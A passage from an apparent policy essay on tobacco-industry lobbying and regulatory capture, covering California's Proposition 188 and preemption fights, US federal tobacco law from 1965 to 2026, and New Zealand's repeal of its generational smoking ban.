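Publicity could still move the Assembly. On 1 June 1993 it voted down both AB 996 and a rival bill by Terry Friedman, a Democrat, to end smoking in most workplaces. Days later it passed AB 996, and newspapers reported that tobacco contributions were buying votes. On 7 June it passed Friedman's bill too, by 47 to 25. Friedman credited voters' outrage. He had an interest in saying so, and the state restaurant association was also lobbying for his bill, but the speed of the reversal gives his account some support.

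### Moving the decision to the state

An industry that is losing in hundreds of cities but not in the fifty statehouses has a reason to want the states to decide. State preemption gives them the decision by barring cities from making their own rules. The tobacco companies had relied on preemption since 1965, when Congress barred states and cities from regulating cigarette labels and advertising.

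Smoking restrictions were popular, which made things difficult for the tobacco industry in the states. In November 1990 Philip Morris flew Willie Brown and several other Californian legislators to New York for a secret meeting. According to Glantz and Balbach's reconstruction from industry papers, Brown advised the industry to write a bill that cancelled local rules, make it look like a comprehensive set of controls, and appear to oppose it. The following July a bill in Sacramento was amended to include weak smoking limits and a preemption clause from a Tobacco Institute draft. Health charities and news organisations then received an industry memo describing the plan, and the resulting criticism killed the bill.

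AB 996, for example, let employers allow smoking wherever the ventilation met an engineering society's standard. Most building codes in the state already included that standard, and the standard included a warning that it was not strict enough to protect workers from secondhand smoke. Health groups wanted to get rid of cigarette vending machines, but the bill provided for electronic locks, which had already failed to keep children from using the machines. The bill also prevented cities from passing stricter rules in the future. Legislators who voted for the bill could still tell their constituents that they had voted to restrict smoking.

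AB 996 later died in a state Senate committee, but Friedman added a preemption clause to his own bill because the restaurant association would support it only if one standard replaced the differing local rules. The clause divided the health groups. The state branches of the lung, heart and cancer charities accepted it because the bill promised smoke-free workplaces. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, the successor to Hanauer and Loveday's group, opposed it, fearing that the industry would weaken the ban and keep the clause. In March 1994 a Senate committee came close to doing so when it voted 6–1 to let restaurants delay and to cancel all future local ordinances. The vote was front-page news, and the next committee removed both changes.

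Friedman's bill became law that July and was extended to bars in January 1998. A state appeals court later ruled that cities could still regulate smoking in ways consistent with the law. Preemption alone doesn't prove capture, because the state law can be stronger than most of the local rules it replaces. Preemption is suspicious when the state rule is weak and the industry drafted it.

Counts of states that preempt local tobacco laws vary with what they include. Glantz and Balbach report that the industry had won preemption in six states by December 1990. *Preemption in tobacco control* (1997), a review in a medical journal, found 29. *A Qualitative Study to Explore Perception of Impacts of Preemption* (2020) reports a peak of more than 31 in the 1990s and 23 in March 2018, including 13 that had written preemption expressly into law. The latest count, in *Preemption in State Tobacco Minimum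 Legal Sales Age Laws in the US*, covers only laws on the minimum age for buying tobacco, and it rose from 19 states to 26 by 2022. Preemption has therefore been spreading again in laws whose stated purpose is to protect young people.

The 1997 review also lists 26 preemption bills introduced in 1996, only two of which passed. Opponents were stopping most of them. But a preemption law that does pass stays in force until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down, and meanwhile it closes every council in the state to the people who had been winning there. An industry can lose nearly every year on those terms and still gain ground. (Attempts to preempt state AI laws use the same device one level up.)

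### Proposition 188

By 1993 local laws guaranteed smoke-free workplaces to nearly two-thirds of California's workers. Philip Morris decided to ask voters to overturn those laws through Proposition 188, and paid about $12.6 million of the $18.9 million that tobacco companies spent on the measure. R. J. Reynolds also contributed, although one of its executives, Tim Hyde, had written privately that the idea was "a bad approach" and would probably fail.

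The measure's text described existing regulation of smoking in public as "inadequate". It began with broad prohibitions, put even broader exceptions near the end in technical language, and had the clause overriding local ordinances on the last line of page nine. The campaign committee called itself Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions. Its billboards promised tough rules, while mailings to smokers described the measure as a chance to "preserve your right to smoke". An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times pointed out that once the measure passed, only a two-thirds vote of the legislature could change it.

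The companies tried to keep a statewide election quiet. Reynolds executives called the plan "a kind of stealth campaign", with 15 million pieces of mail and no television. Their campaign committee had an unlisted telephone number. When the League of Women Voters arranged a broadcast debate, the committee refused to send anyone, and the league cancelled it. The strategy worked for months. An independent poll in mid-July showed the measure ahead by 52% to 38%, and in mid-September voters were evenly split. At the end of September the official opposition had $90,000 in the bank.

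On 17 October a non-profit advertising agency began a neutral $4 million campaign with money from the California Wellness Foundation, a health charity. The advertisements listed the official arguments for and against the measure, their signatories and the main donors. American Tobacco had privately predicted that $3 million of such advertising "virtually dooms our campaign". Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights threatened broadcasters with complaints to the federal regulator, and many stations then named the tobacco companies in the committee's commercials. On 8 November the measure lost by 71% to 29%, and in every county. A columnist for the Daily Bruin (1994), a student newspaper in Los Angeles, had expected voting yes to be "an easy call" before finding out who had drafted the measure.

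Publicity seems to have worked at least as much by telling people what the measure would do as by naming its sponsor. Early in the year, the American Cancer Society had paid for a poll that told people Philip Morris was behind a measure to loosen smoking rules and overturn local laws. Seventy per cent opposed it and 24% supported it, very close to the result. But the question revealed the sponsor and the contents together, so the poll can't separate their effects. Among people who voted no, 38% said they wanted to protect smoke-free places and 22% cited the sponsor. Despite the publicity, 17% of those who voted yes thought it was an anti-smoking law.

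The industry was also at a disadvantage because it needed people to vote yes, and confused voters tend to vote no. Once Friedman's bill had passed, a no vote also kept the new workplace ban. On most other tobacco measures in California, the companies wanted a no vote, and they did better. The later figures in the table come from UCSF (1999), Consumer Watchdog and the campaign group ASH's *California Tobacco Tax Referendum*.

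| Year | Measure | Industry spending | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Limits on indoor smoking | $6.4 million against | Won |
| 1980 | Milder limits | $2.7 million against | Won |
| 1988 | Tax of 25 cents a pack | $21.4 million against | Lost |
| 1994 | Proposition 188 | $18.9 million in favour | Lost |
| 1998 | Tax of 50 cents a pack | $29.4 million against | Lost |
| 2006 | Cigarette tax | $56.7 million against (two companies) | Won |
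| 2012 | Tax of $1 a pack | $47 million against | Won |

A few weeks before the 2012 vote, the tax had widespread support. It would have paid for cancer research. The companies avoided arguing against the research and said the money would fund a bureaucracy. They won, much as they had in 1978 by shifting the debate to cost. Voters approved a $2 tax in 2016, so they passed three of the five tax increases here. The legislature had passed none of the 37 put before it between 1967 and 1986. This is decent evidence that the industry was weaker with the public than with legislators, though campaigners only pay to put a tax on the ballot when they think it can win, and some of the 37 bills may never have had a chance.

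### Attention, organisation and tax money

Hyde did not think public attention was his industry's main problem. The real trouble, he wrote in 1994, was the "hundreds of millions" that the other side had from Proposition 99. This was the tobacco tax of 1988, which reserved 20% of its revenue for programmes against smoking. Almost overnight California went from spending next to nothing to spending over $100 million a year, some of it on local coalitions that pressed councils for ordinances. By 1994 one or two were passing every week. More recent figures fit his view. *Tobacco policy coverage in California jurisdictions* (2025) cites nearly 400 local ordinances on flavoured tobacco across the country, about 80% of them in California or Massachusetts, and those were the first two states to fund large programmes from tobacco taxes. (Preemption in other states, and the politics of these two, may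 account for part of the gap.)

On this explanation, winning one highly publicised vote paid for years of organising on votes that drew less attention. But by mid-1994 legislators had moved $190 million of the money into medical services, with the state medical association lobbying for the change. The health charities bargained in private and made little effort to rouse the public, and Glantz and Balbach think legislators felt freer to divert the money as memories of the election faded. A recession gave them another reason to do so. A judge ruled in December 1994 that the latest diversion was illegal. For several years, though, the fifth step of the argument, that voters stay attentive long enough, had failed for a programme that those voters had created.

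Falling smoking rates are another possible explanation, since they leave fewer people to object to a ban. According to *A Special Role for Lawyers in a Social Norm Change Movement*, the share of Californian adults who smoked fell from 22.7% in 1988 to 14.0% in 2006. However, the laws and programmes caused some of that decline, so it cannot fully explain them. It also cannot explain why councils and the state legislature treated the industry so differently over the same years, since both had the same smokers as constituents.

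Statistical studies of how the laws spread support more than one account. *Bottom-Up Federalism* (Shipan and Volden 2006) found that smoking laws moved up from cities to states, but that this depended on how professional the state's legislature was and how strong its health advocates were. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden 2008) studied the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. It found that city officials learned from earlier adopters, copied bigger cities, worried about losing business to their neighbours and responded to pressure from state governments, all of which they could do without hearing from voters.

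Julianna Pacheco's *The Social Contagion Model* (2012) gives voters a larger role. In this model, a smoking law in one state changes opinion in nearby states, and officials there pass similar laws or risk losing office. Pacheco found support for this in individual and state-level data, but her test depends on estimates of state opinion over time, which she admits have not been very good. The two accounts are compatible, because health advocates can tell legislators that opinion has changed.

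Pacheco also says, in the University of Michigan's *Public opinion lights the fire for politicians to adopt anti-smoking bans*, that smoking laws are unusual because people easily understand them and experience them directly. Anyone eating in a restaurant could tell whether the council had acted on smoke. Yet even on this issue, with most of the public behind them from the start, campaigners lost statewide in 1978 and 1980, and in 1994 they were short of money until outside donors contributed three weeks before the vote.

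## Tobacco in Washington

Smoking has often been front-page news in Washington, yet tobacco companies have still gotten wording they wanted into federal law. In most of these fights, voters could easily learn that Congress or a regulator was acting against smoking, but it was much harder to find out which clauses the industry had gained.

### The 1965 warning label

In January 1964 the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief spokesman on public health, published a report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer in men. He released it on a Saturday, partly to get it into the Sunday newspapers. That summer the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, issued a rule requiring cigarette packets and advertisements to warn that smoking may cause death from cancer and other diseases. Some states were considering warnings of their own.

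Congress overrode the Federal Trade Commission's warning rules with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965. The act required packets to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", with no mention of cancer or death. Advertisements needed no warning. The act also barred the commission, states and cities from requiring any other health statement on packets or, until mid-1969, any health statement in advertisements. The journalist Elizabeth Drew titled her Atlantic account of the act *The Quiet Victory of the Cigarette Lobby* (1965).

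A voter who heard only that Congress had required a health warning on cigarettes would have thought the industry had lost. The sixth step failed because an alarmed public got a weak rule that blocked stronger ones. The third step, that voters will vote on the issue, was also doubtful, because about four in ten adults smoked and few people, smokers or not, choose a congressman based on the wording of a cigarette label.

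The label later helped the companies in court because they could argue that smokers had known the risk. A second act, passed in 1970, banned cigarette advertising on television and radio but also widened the limits on state law. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that these wider limits blocked some of smokers' claims that the companies had failed to warn them.

### Hearings, leaks and a lost case

On 14 April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told a House subcommittee, under oath and on camera, that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, newspapers were printing extracts from internal Brown & Williamson papers that a former law-firm employee had copied. In one paper from 1963, Brown & Williamson's top lawyer wrote that the company was in "the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

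Few regulatory issues get publicity like that. But the Republicans won the House that November, and Henry Waxman, the Californian Democrat who had run the hearings, lost his chairmanship. Control of the parent committee went to Thomas Bliley, whose district included Richmond, Virginia, where Philip Morris had an enormous cigarette factory. The investigation stopped. Hardly anyone can have voted Republican to stop it, since the election was mostly about taxes, crime and Bill Clinton, so the third step failed through issue bundling.

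The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, tried another route. Its commissioner, David Kessler, argued that existing law already covered cigarettes because nicotine was a drug and cigarettes were devices for delivering it. He proposed a rule in August 1995, received more than 700,000 comments, and issued the final version a year later, during a presidential campaign and with Clinton's public backing. The rule set a national minimum age of 18 for buying cigarettes and restricted vending machines and advertising that reached children.

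The Supreme Court struck down the rule 5–4 in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* in March 2000. The majority accepted that tobacco was "perhaps the single most significant threat to public health in the United States", a line that health groups quote in Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). But it reasoned that drug law would require the FDA to ban anything so dangerous. Since 1965, Congress had passed six tobacco laws that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale, so it plainly had not wanted a ban.

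The labelling act was the first of those six. Congress had passed it in response to alarm about smoking, but 35 years later it helped the companies escape regulation. The fourth step failed here because voters cannot remove Supreme Court justices. The ruling benefited the industry but was not necessarily capture, since the majority may have read the statute correctly.

### How the McCain bill became a tax

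Congress had by then passed up a chance to give the FDA this power. In June 1997 the big tobacco companies reached a national deal with state attorneys general, who were suing them for the cost of treating sick smokers. They agreed to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept FDA regulation in return for limits on future lawsuits, which only Congress could grant. Senator John McCain, an Arizona Republican, wrote a tougher version, which his committee approved by 19 votes to 1 in April 1998. It would have cost the companies about $516 billion, raised the price of a packet by $1.10 over five years, and given the companies much weaker protection from lawsuits.

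The companies walked out and spent about $40 million on advertising against the bill. They attacked it as a huge tax on working people that would pay for bigger government, and barely defended smoking. The attack was partly true, because smokers would have borne most of the cost and are poorer than average. Meanwhile, senators loaded the bill with unrelated tax cuts and anti-drug programmes. On 17 June, 57 of them voted to end debate, three short of the 60 needed.

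As with background checks for gun buyers in 2013, the bill failed even though a majority of senators supported it. Here the weak point was the second step, that voters want something other than what the industry wants, which the companies had attacked much as they had in California in 1978. It is hard to tell how many minds the advertisements changed. Health groups were also divided over whether to grant the companies any legal protection, and some conservatives would have opposed a bill of that size anyway. But a senator who voted no could now tell constituents that he had stopped a tax, which made siding with the industry less dangerous.

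### The Master Settlement Agreement

Five months later the companies got a cheaper deal without Congress. In the Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998, the four largest manufacturers promised 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, with payments continuing after that. The other four states had settled earlier. The companies also gave up billboards, cartoon characters in advertising and most sponsorship, and closed the Tobacco Institute. The states dropped their lawsuits, and the FDA gained no new powers.

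Each company pays according to how many cigarettes it sells now, regardless of the harm it did in the past. The payments therefore work much like a smaller version of the tax the companies had just defeated. The biggest manufacturers raised their prices by 45 cents a packet as soon as they had signed, but a rival that had not signed would owe nothing and could undercut them.

The agreement deals with this partly by making the states share the loss. If the participating companies' combined market share falls more than two percentage points below its 1997 level, and the settlement was a significant cause, their payments shrink by 3% for each further point. If they lose 7 points, the first 2 do not count, and the other 5 reduce the payments by 5 × 3 = 15%, which is $1.2 billion in a year when they would have owed $8 billion.

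A state can avoid its part of the reduction by passing and diligently enforcing a law against undercutting. The law makes companies outside the agreement put roughly what they would have owed as participants into escrow, a locked account that the state can draw on if it wins a judgment against them. Otherwise the companies get the money back after 25 years. The states passed such laws because a state without one could lose its entire payment for the year. Smaller companies could also join the agreement, and those that joined early had a good reason to stay small, because they owed nothing unless they grew well beyond their old market share.

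This looks a lot like entry-barrier capture. The public health defence is that cheap cigarettes attract young smokers, and that a company paying nothing towards the harm it causes has an unfair advantage. But the states also gained a financial interest in the big companies doing well. When an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris in 2003 to post a $12 billion bond before appealing against a verdict, many state attorneys general asked for a smaller bond because they feared losing their payments.

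Most attorneys general are elected, so voters could in principle have punished them for the deal. But most voters didn't know about the adjustment for lost market share, because news coverage focused on the $206 billion.

### The market leader asks for regulation

Philip Morris had been preparing for regulation since at least 1963, when its head of research worried about having to prove cigarette additives safe, according to *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered*. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence* reports that in 1999, while the industry was still fighting the FDA in court, Philip Morris said in an internal presentation that it was "desirable to work with regulators" on unsettled questions about less harmful products. Soon afterwards, the company was publicly asking Congress to let the FDA regulate tobacco.

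*Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) uses the company's own documents to examine why it sought regulation. The documents show that managers thought the company's terrible reputation was hurting its share price, political influence and staff morale. They expected regulation to make the company look legitimate and responsible, and thought it might improve its position in lawsuits. Regulation also suited the company's preferred account of smoking as a risky choice made by informed adults. The documents are good evidence of motive, but they cannot show that the company got what it hoped for, since Congress did not act until four years after the article appeared.

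Its competitors suspected a simpler motive. Philip Morris sold about half of all American cigarettes, most of them Marlboros. If nobody can advertise freely, smokers tend to stay with the brand they know. R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard fought the bill, and opponents nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". (AI companies that favour regulation of their own industry meet a similar suspicion.)

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act passed the Senate by 79 votes to 17 in June 2009, with support from both the main health charities and Philip Morris. It gave the FDA the authority over tobacco that the Supreme Court had denied it and ordered it to bring back most of the 1996 rule. It also banned misleading descriptions such as "light" and required picture warnings covering half of the front and back of the packet. Several of its provisions can be read both as protecting public health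 and as sheltering the market leader.

| Provision | As a health measure | As a shelter for Philip Morris |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA must approve new products | Keeps more harmful or addictive products off the market | Cigarettes on sale by 15 February 2007 can stay without review |
| Limits on marketing | Fewer children see it | Rivals find it harder to win over Marlboro smokers |
| Ban on flavoured cigarettes, except menthol | Removes sweet and fruity flavours | Spares the one flavour that sold in large numbers |
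| Power over nicotine levels | The FDA could make cigarettes much less addictive | It may not cut nicotine to zero or ban cigarettes |

Marlboro never had to pass the test that new tobacco products usually face. Under that test, a manufacturer has to show that its product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health", counting both the smokers who might quit and the non-smokers who might start.

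The health reading still has a lot in its favour. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on the effects of bills, expected the law to reduce smoking by about 11% among minors and 2% among adults over ten years. Even if the shelter reading is right, the public was probably better off with the law than without it, so this was weak capture at most. Several of Philip Morris's competitors sued over the marketing limits within months, and Philip Morris did not join them, which gives the shelter reading some support.

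The FDA's record since then is less encouraging. *Compromise or Capitulation?*, a critique that Glantz co-wrote in 2009, pointed out that the agency would have to consider matters such as "technical achievability" and the risk of a black market before setting any product standard. It predicted years of lawsuits. It also criticized the law for preempting state product standards, since states had used them to make cigarettes less likely to start fires while the industry was blocking federal action.

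By the summer of 2025 the FDA had put into effect no final rule that would greatly reduce the harm from tobacco, according to FDLI's *Is the FDA Nicotine-Reduction Rule for Cigarettes Dead?*, written by a former policy director at the agency's tobacco centre. Final rules need White House approval, and he thinks they stall there unless a statute or a court sets a deadline. He counts only two substantive final rules, both for the picture warnings, and both had such deadlines. He leaves out the 2016 rule that extended the law to e-cigarettes. An appeals court struck down the first set of warnings in 2012, as *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* recounts, and a judge blocked the second in January 2025. The judge ruled that the FDA could not add two warnings to the nine that Congress had listed, Raymond reported. The fifth step failed here, because voters had a law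 to point to but few of them followed the rulemaking.

### Menthol

Menthol cools the throat and makes smoke less harsh. When Congress banned other flavours in cigarettes, it exempted menthol (Gaulkin, Petrikovsky and Clissold, 2025, *Into the Ashtray*). People on both sides saw the exemption as necessary to pass the bill. Seven former federal health secretaries had publicly objected to it in 2008, but Congress left the question to the FDA. The agency's scientific advisers reported in 2011 that removing menthol cigarettes would benefit public health.

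The FDA proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes only in 2022, and according to the former policy director, it did so to end a lawsuit it might have lost. The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026) reports that menthols make up more than a third of cigarettes sold and that about 80% of Black smokers use them. Researchers estimated that a ban could prevent 650,000 early deaths over four decades. The FDA received 175,000 comments on the proposal, and a Rutgers University study found that 97% were form letters opposing the ban. Nearly half of the letters used the same language as campaigns run by Reynolds or Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA. Most carried no identifying details, so nobody knows how many came from people who had thought about the question.

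The FDA missed its August 2023 deadline and sent a final version of the menthol ban to the White House that October, according to Tobacco Reporter's *New Administration Withdraws FDA’s Menthol Ban Bid*. White House officials then held dozens of meetings with interested groups, including police and civil rights organisations that had taken tobacco money and warned that a ban would lead to illegal sales and biased policing. In April 2024 the health secretary, Xavier Becerra, postponed the ban indefinitely, saying that the rule had attracted "historic attention" and needed more conversations.

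The 2024 election explains the delay better than the number of comments does. President Biden needed Black voters that November, and his officials were worried about how menthol smokers among them would react. Agencies usually respond to the substance of comments and discount repetition, and in 1996 the FDA finished Clinton's rule on sales to children within a year after receiving four times as many. Clinton also faced an election, but almost nobody defends selling tobacco to children.

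So the fourth step held, in that officials were thinking hard about voters. But they expected the ban's opponents to care more than its supporters, as in the gun debate. They were also guessing at latent opinion, with help from an industry that had paid for some of the opposition they were hearing. It is unclear whether this was capture, because some of the opposition was sincere and elected officials are supposed to worry about voters.

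The Trump administration withdrew the proposal on 21 January 2025, its second day in office. Network for Public Health Law's *Three Federal Tobacco Regulatory Measures Up for Change in 2025* (2025) concludes that the industry's investment in Trump appears to have paid off. A Reynolds subsidiary had given $8.5 million to the main super PAC supporting him, more than any other corporate donor. The timing is consistent with this, but the new administration was hostile to regulation in general. The donation also doesn't explain why the rule had already spent fifteen months in Biden's White House.

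### Nicotine

A rule on nicotine could do more than a menthol ban, because it would apply to nearly all cigarettes. Trump's first FDA commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, championed the idea, and in October 2018 he and the health secretary called it their top priority on tobacco. A year later, the government dropped it from its list of planned rules without explanation. Fortune (2019) reported that Altria's shares rose 3.1% that day.

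The Biden administration formally proposed FDA's *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* (2025) on 16 January 2025, four days before leaving office. The rule would cap nicotine at 0.70 milligrams per gram of tobacco, low enough to make cigarettes minimally addictive. Bloomberg Government's *Tobacco Industry Fights Biden’s Proposed Cigarette Nicotine Cut* (2025) reports that manufacturers said the cap amounted to zero, which the 2009 act forbids. A lawyer who represents tobacco companies questioned whether the FDA had properly considered technical achievability, as critics of the act's achievability clause had predicted.

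In September 2025 the administration left the nicotine proposal off its list of planned rules, and no final rule has followed. The proposal had attracted nearly 5,000 comments, compared with 175,000 for menthol. The first step failed on nicotine because investors were following the issue far more closely than voters were.

### Flavoured vapes

E-cigarettes arrived after February 2007, so the 2009 act treats all of them as new products. The FDA brought them under the act in 2016 but postponed reviewing those already on sale, and in 2017 it extended the delay. A court cancelled the extension in 2019. By then Gottlieb, who had granted the extension, was describing an "epidemic-level rise" in vaping by young people.

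This time public alarm had some effect. The FDA went on to reject millions of applications, mostly for products in sweet flavours that appeal to children. But it has struggled to keep such products out of shops, which have sold unauthorised fruit and sweet flavours for years. By some estimates, disposable vapes from China make up 80% of American sales (Perrone, 2026, *FDA move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches into U.S. blindsides officials*).

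Trump promised in his first term to act against flavoured vapes, backed away, and in 2024 pledged to "save" vaping. On 5 May 2026 the FDA (2026) authorised the first vapes that taste of neither tobacco nor menthol. The manufacturer, Glas, fits them with a lock that opens only after users prove their age and pair the device with a phone. An FDA memo later showed that smokers using the mango and blueberry versions did not do significantly better than those using a tobacco flavour (Perrone, 2026, *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*). Earlier menthol vapes had met that standard. The FDA answered that the lock would stop children from using the vapes, so the flavours did not need to offer adults any extra benefit.

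Three days after that authorisation, the FDA published six pages of guidance with much wider effects. Companies whose applications have passed an early stage of review may now sell e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches without authorisation and without fear of enforcement. In their complaint, filed in July, the health groups warn that this could cover thousands of products. An FDA official said 100 to 200 could benefit immediately. The agency did not ask for public comments, and some of the officials who enforce the vaping rules learned of the change only the night before. The commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned within days, after industry lobbyists had complained about him for months.

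The guidance could produce both kinds of capture. It relaxes a requirement that Congress wrote into law, and it may favour large companies. Brian King, who used to run the FDA's tobacco centre and now works for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, expects large companies to benefit because they can afford the studies that a serious application needs. A lobbyist for smaller vaping firms shares this worry.

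But a looser policy on vapes is not obviously against the public interest. Most health researchers think vaping is much less harmful than smoking, and a smoker who switches gains a lot. The number of American teenagers who vape has also fallen, from more than 6 million in 2019 to about 1.4 million in 2025. That decline probably made the issue less politically pressing, which would be another failure of the fifth step. The strongest grounds for suspicion are that the FDA made a major change without consulting its own specialists or the public, while Reynolds and Altria were giving millions to groups and projects that Trump favoured.

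In September 2026 Altria's vape and pouch subsidiaries sued to overturn the FDA's rule for reviewing new products. Reynolds, which had fought Philip Morris over the 2009 act, asked to join the suit, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*. The law gives the FDA 180 days to decide on an application, but *Altria CEO says 'responsibility needs to be at the heart'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports chief executive Sal Mancuso's complaint that some reviews had taken six years while illegal imports filled the shops. The 2009 act may have been meant to shelter established companies, but an entry barrier helps them only if it is enforced, and this one was holding back their own new products.

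On 28 September the FDA (2026) announced that it intended to consider replacing the rule, and in October a judge paused the case at the request of both sides.

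## New Zealand's repealed smoking law and Britain's generational ban

New Zealand and Britain both passed laws banning the sale of tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. A new government in New Zealand repealed its law in 2024, before the ban had begun. Britain's law survived a change of government, and its ban starts on 1 January 2027. The two cases help test the third step of the argument, that people will vote based on the issue. Smoking is easy to understand, and surveys in both countries found support for a ban. If voters won't act on a subject like this, they are even less likely to act on bank capital requirements.

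### What New Zealand passed and repealed

New Zealand's Parliament passed the law in December 2022, under a Labour government. *Looking back and planning ahead* (Hoek, Waa and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a campaign by Māori leaders, whose people smoke at nearly three times the rate of New Zealanders of European descent. The law would have closed nine in ten tobacco outlets, cut the nicotine in cigarettes to an essentially non-addictive level and banned sales to anyone born after a set date. Modelling suggested that the nicotine limit, which was close to the one the FDA proposed in 2025, would reduce smoking fastest.

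The start dates below come from the NZ Herald, and the nicotine limit from Russell McVeagh's *Government implements its commitment to reverse regulation of smoked tobacco products*. The 2022 survey figures come from a briefing by three University of Otago researchers for the Public Health Communication Centre.

| Measure | Due to start | Recent quitters (for / against) | Smokers (for / against) |
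|---|---|---|---|
| About 600 tobacco shops, down from 6,000 | July 2024 | 69% / 27% | 40% / 54% |
| At most 0.8 mg of nicotine per gram | April 2025 | 75% / 16% | 48% / 32% |
| No sales to anyone born from 2009 on | 2027 | 70% / 24% | 59% / 33% |

A 2023 survey of young people found even broader support for closing shops and for the generational ban. The researchers, who opposed the repeal, acknowledge that nobody had recently surveyed adults in general. The figures also don't show how many people would change their vote over smoking.

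Labour lost the October 2023 election, and the centre-right National Party formed a coalition with two smaller parties, ACT and New Zealand First. National agreed with New Zealand First to remove all three measures by March 2024. Parliament repealed them at the end of February under urgency, a procedure that cuts short the usual scrutiny. Campaigners had gathered 53,000 signatures against the repeal, according to Health Coalition Aotearoa, an alliance of health groups.

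Accounts differ on how much voters had heard about the repeal before the election. The Otago researchers say that no party campaigned on it and that, as far as they know, it never came up during the campaign. The NZ Herald reports that New Zealand First did campaign on it, and that ACT counted the extra tobacco tax in its alternative budget. New Zealand First's manifesto included repeal, so a diligent voter could have found it. National's supporters had much less warning. The party voted against the law in 2022, but mainly because it objected to the order of the measures, and its health spokesman, Shane Reti, wanted to limit nicotine sooner.

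Nicola Willis, the incoming finance minister, said the smaller parties had been "insistent" on repeal (RNZ, 2023). National also needed money, because the coalition deal had ruled out the tax on foreign buyers that was meant to pay for its tax cuts. The smoking law would have reduced tobacco tax receipts, and the better it worked, the more revenue the government would have lost. Labour's Ayesha Verrall replied that repeal would cause deaths and increase health spending later.

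### Bundling or capture?

Issue bundling predicts much of this. National could give up a popular smoking law in exchange for tax cuts and a majority, as long as few of its supporters would leave over smoking. Under New Zealand's proportional voting system, parties also often settle the government's programme in private after the election, so voters in 2023 were choosing between bundles whose contents the parties had yet to negotiate. National's coalition partners, ACT and New Zealand First, had won less than 15% of the vote between them.

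The election of November 2026 was a better test, since voters had known about the repeal for nearly three years. At an August forum that National and New Zealand First declined to attend, Labour promised to restore the generational ban, according to Health Coalition Aotearoa's *Election 2026* (2026). The coalition won 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority. But ACT and New Zealand First, the two parties that had insisted on repeal, won 25 seats, or 19% of the total (MacManus, *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*, 2026). The left could not form a government even with Opportunity, a centrist party with seven seats. At the end of November, National was negotiating with Opportunity to stay in power.

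These results don't show what voters thought of the repeal. Some New Zealand First supporters may have liked it, and National may have lost a few votes over it. But there is no sign that voters punished the repeal enough to deter the next government from doing the same.

Bundling explains how ministers were politically able to repeal the law, but not why they wanted to. One possible reason is industry influence. Cancer Society New Zealand's *Aotearoa New Zealand Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025) lists at least ten reported connections between the government and the industry or groups linked to it. Two former senior New Zealand First staff members hold senior posts at Philip Morris, and one of them attended the new ministers' swearing-in. Casey Costello, the New Zealand First minister who led the repeal, had chaired the Taxpayers' Union, a lobby group that has received tobacco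 money. The society found no declared donations from tobacco companies to any party.

Costello's office also sent health officials a document that proposed freezing the cigarette tax for three years and described nicotine as no more harmful than caffeine. She first denied that the document existed and later said she didn't know who had written it. The Chief Ombudsman ruled that she had acted unlawfully in withholding it. Some of its phrases resemble the industry's, but its authorship remains unproven.

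Ministers also used arguments that tobacco companies had made. They said the law would feed a black market and lead to more shop robberies, although officials had advised that it would probably reduce crime. The overlap is weak evidence of capture, because shopkeepers were making the same argument and had their own reasons to worry. A party that dislikes prohibition could also reach the same position without lobbying.

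Costello says "the industry has no involvement in the government's smokefree or health policies" (Indian Weekender, *NZ Sees Sharpest Fall In Global Tobacco Interference Index*). A link between lobbyists and a minister is very hard to prove, according to a podcast on the affair (RNZ, 2024).

On Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, the repeal clearly moved policy towards what the industry wanted and, on most accounts, away from the public interest. There is much less evidence that the industry caused the repeal. The government had its own financial motive, because the cigarette sales that the law would have ended produced tax revenue as well as company profits. On present evidence, bundling and the tax revenue explain the repeal better than capture does.

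The case for regulatory capture is stronger for another, less prominent decision. In July 2024 Costello halved the tax on heated tobacco, which users warm in a device instead of burning. Officials told her that Philip Morris, the only supplier, would benefit most and that there was no strong evidence that the product helped people quit smoking. The government set aside NZ$216 million to cover the lost revenue. According to RNZ (2024), a Cabinet paper estimated that 7,200 smokers could switch. If the tax cut used the whole amount, it would cost NZ$30,000 for each of those smokers.

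There is also evidence of what the company intended. A leaked Philip Morris plan from 2017 proposed targeting parties including New Zealand First to get better rules for such products. RNZ's *Nicotine lobbyists said Winston Peters was 'very powerful' and 'very industry friendly'* (2025) describes a 2019 memo claiming that Philip Morris had given the party draft regulation, and adding: "This is supposed to be secret." The memo's author lobbied for JUUL, a rival company, and was reporting the claim secondhand. Peters, who leads New Zealand First, called RNZ's questions a "tissue of baseless accusations". Philip Morris said it had no part in preparing the documents and had every right to talk to politicians. The party's manifesto had promised to remove the tax on heated tobacco altogether, so the policy was public, though probably very few voters knew about it.

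### Why Britain's ban survived

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced Britain's generational ban in late 2023, shortly before the coalition in New Zealand agreed to drop that country's ban. The bill reached Parliament in March 2024 and lapsed that May, when Sunak called an election. Labour won and brought the bill back in November with additions, including a ban on advertising vapes and other nicotine products and wider powers to restrict smoking outdoors. It became law on 29 April 2026.

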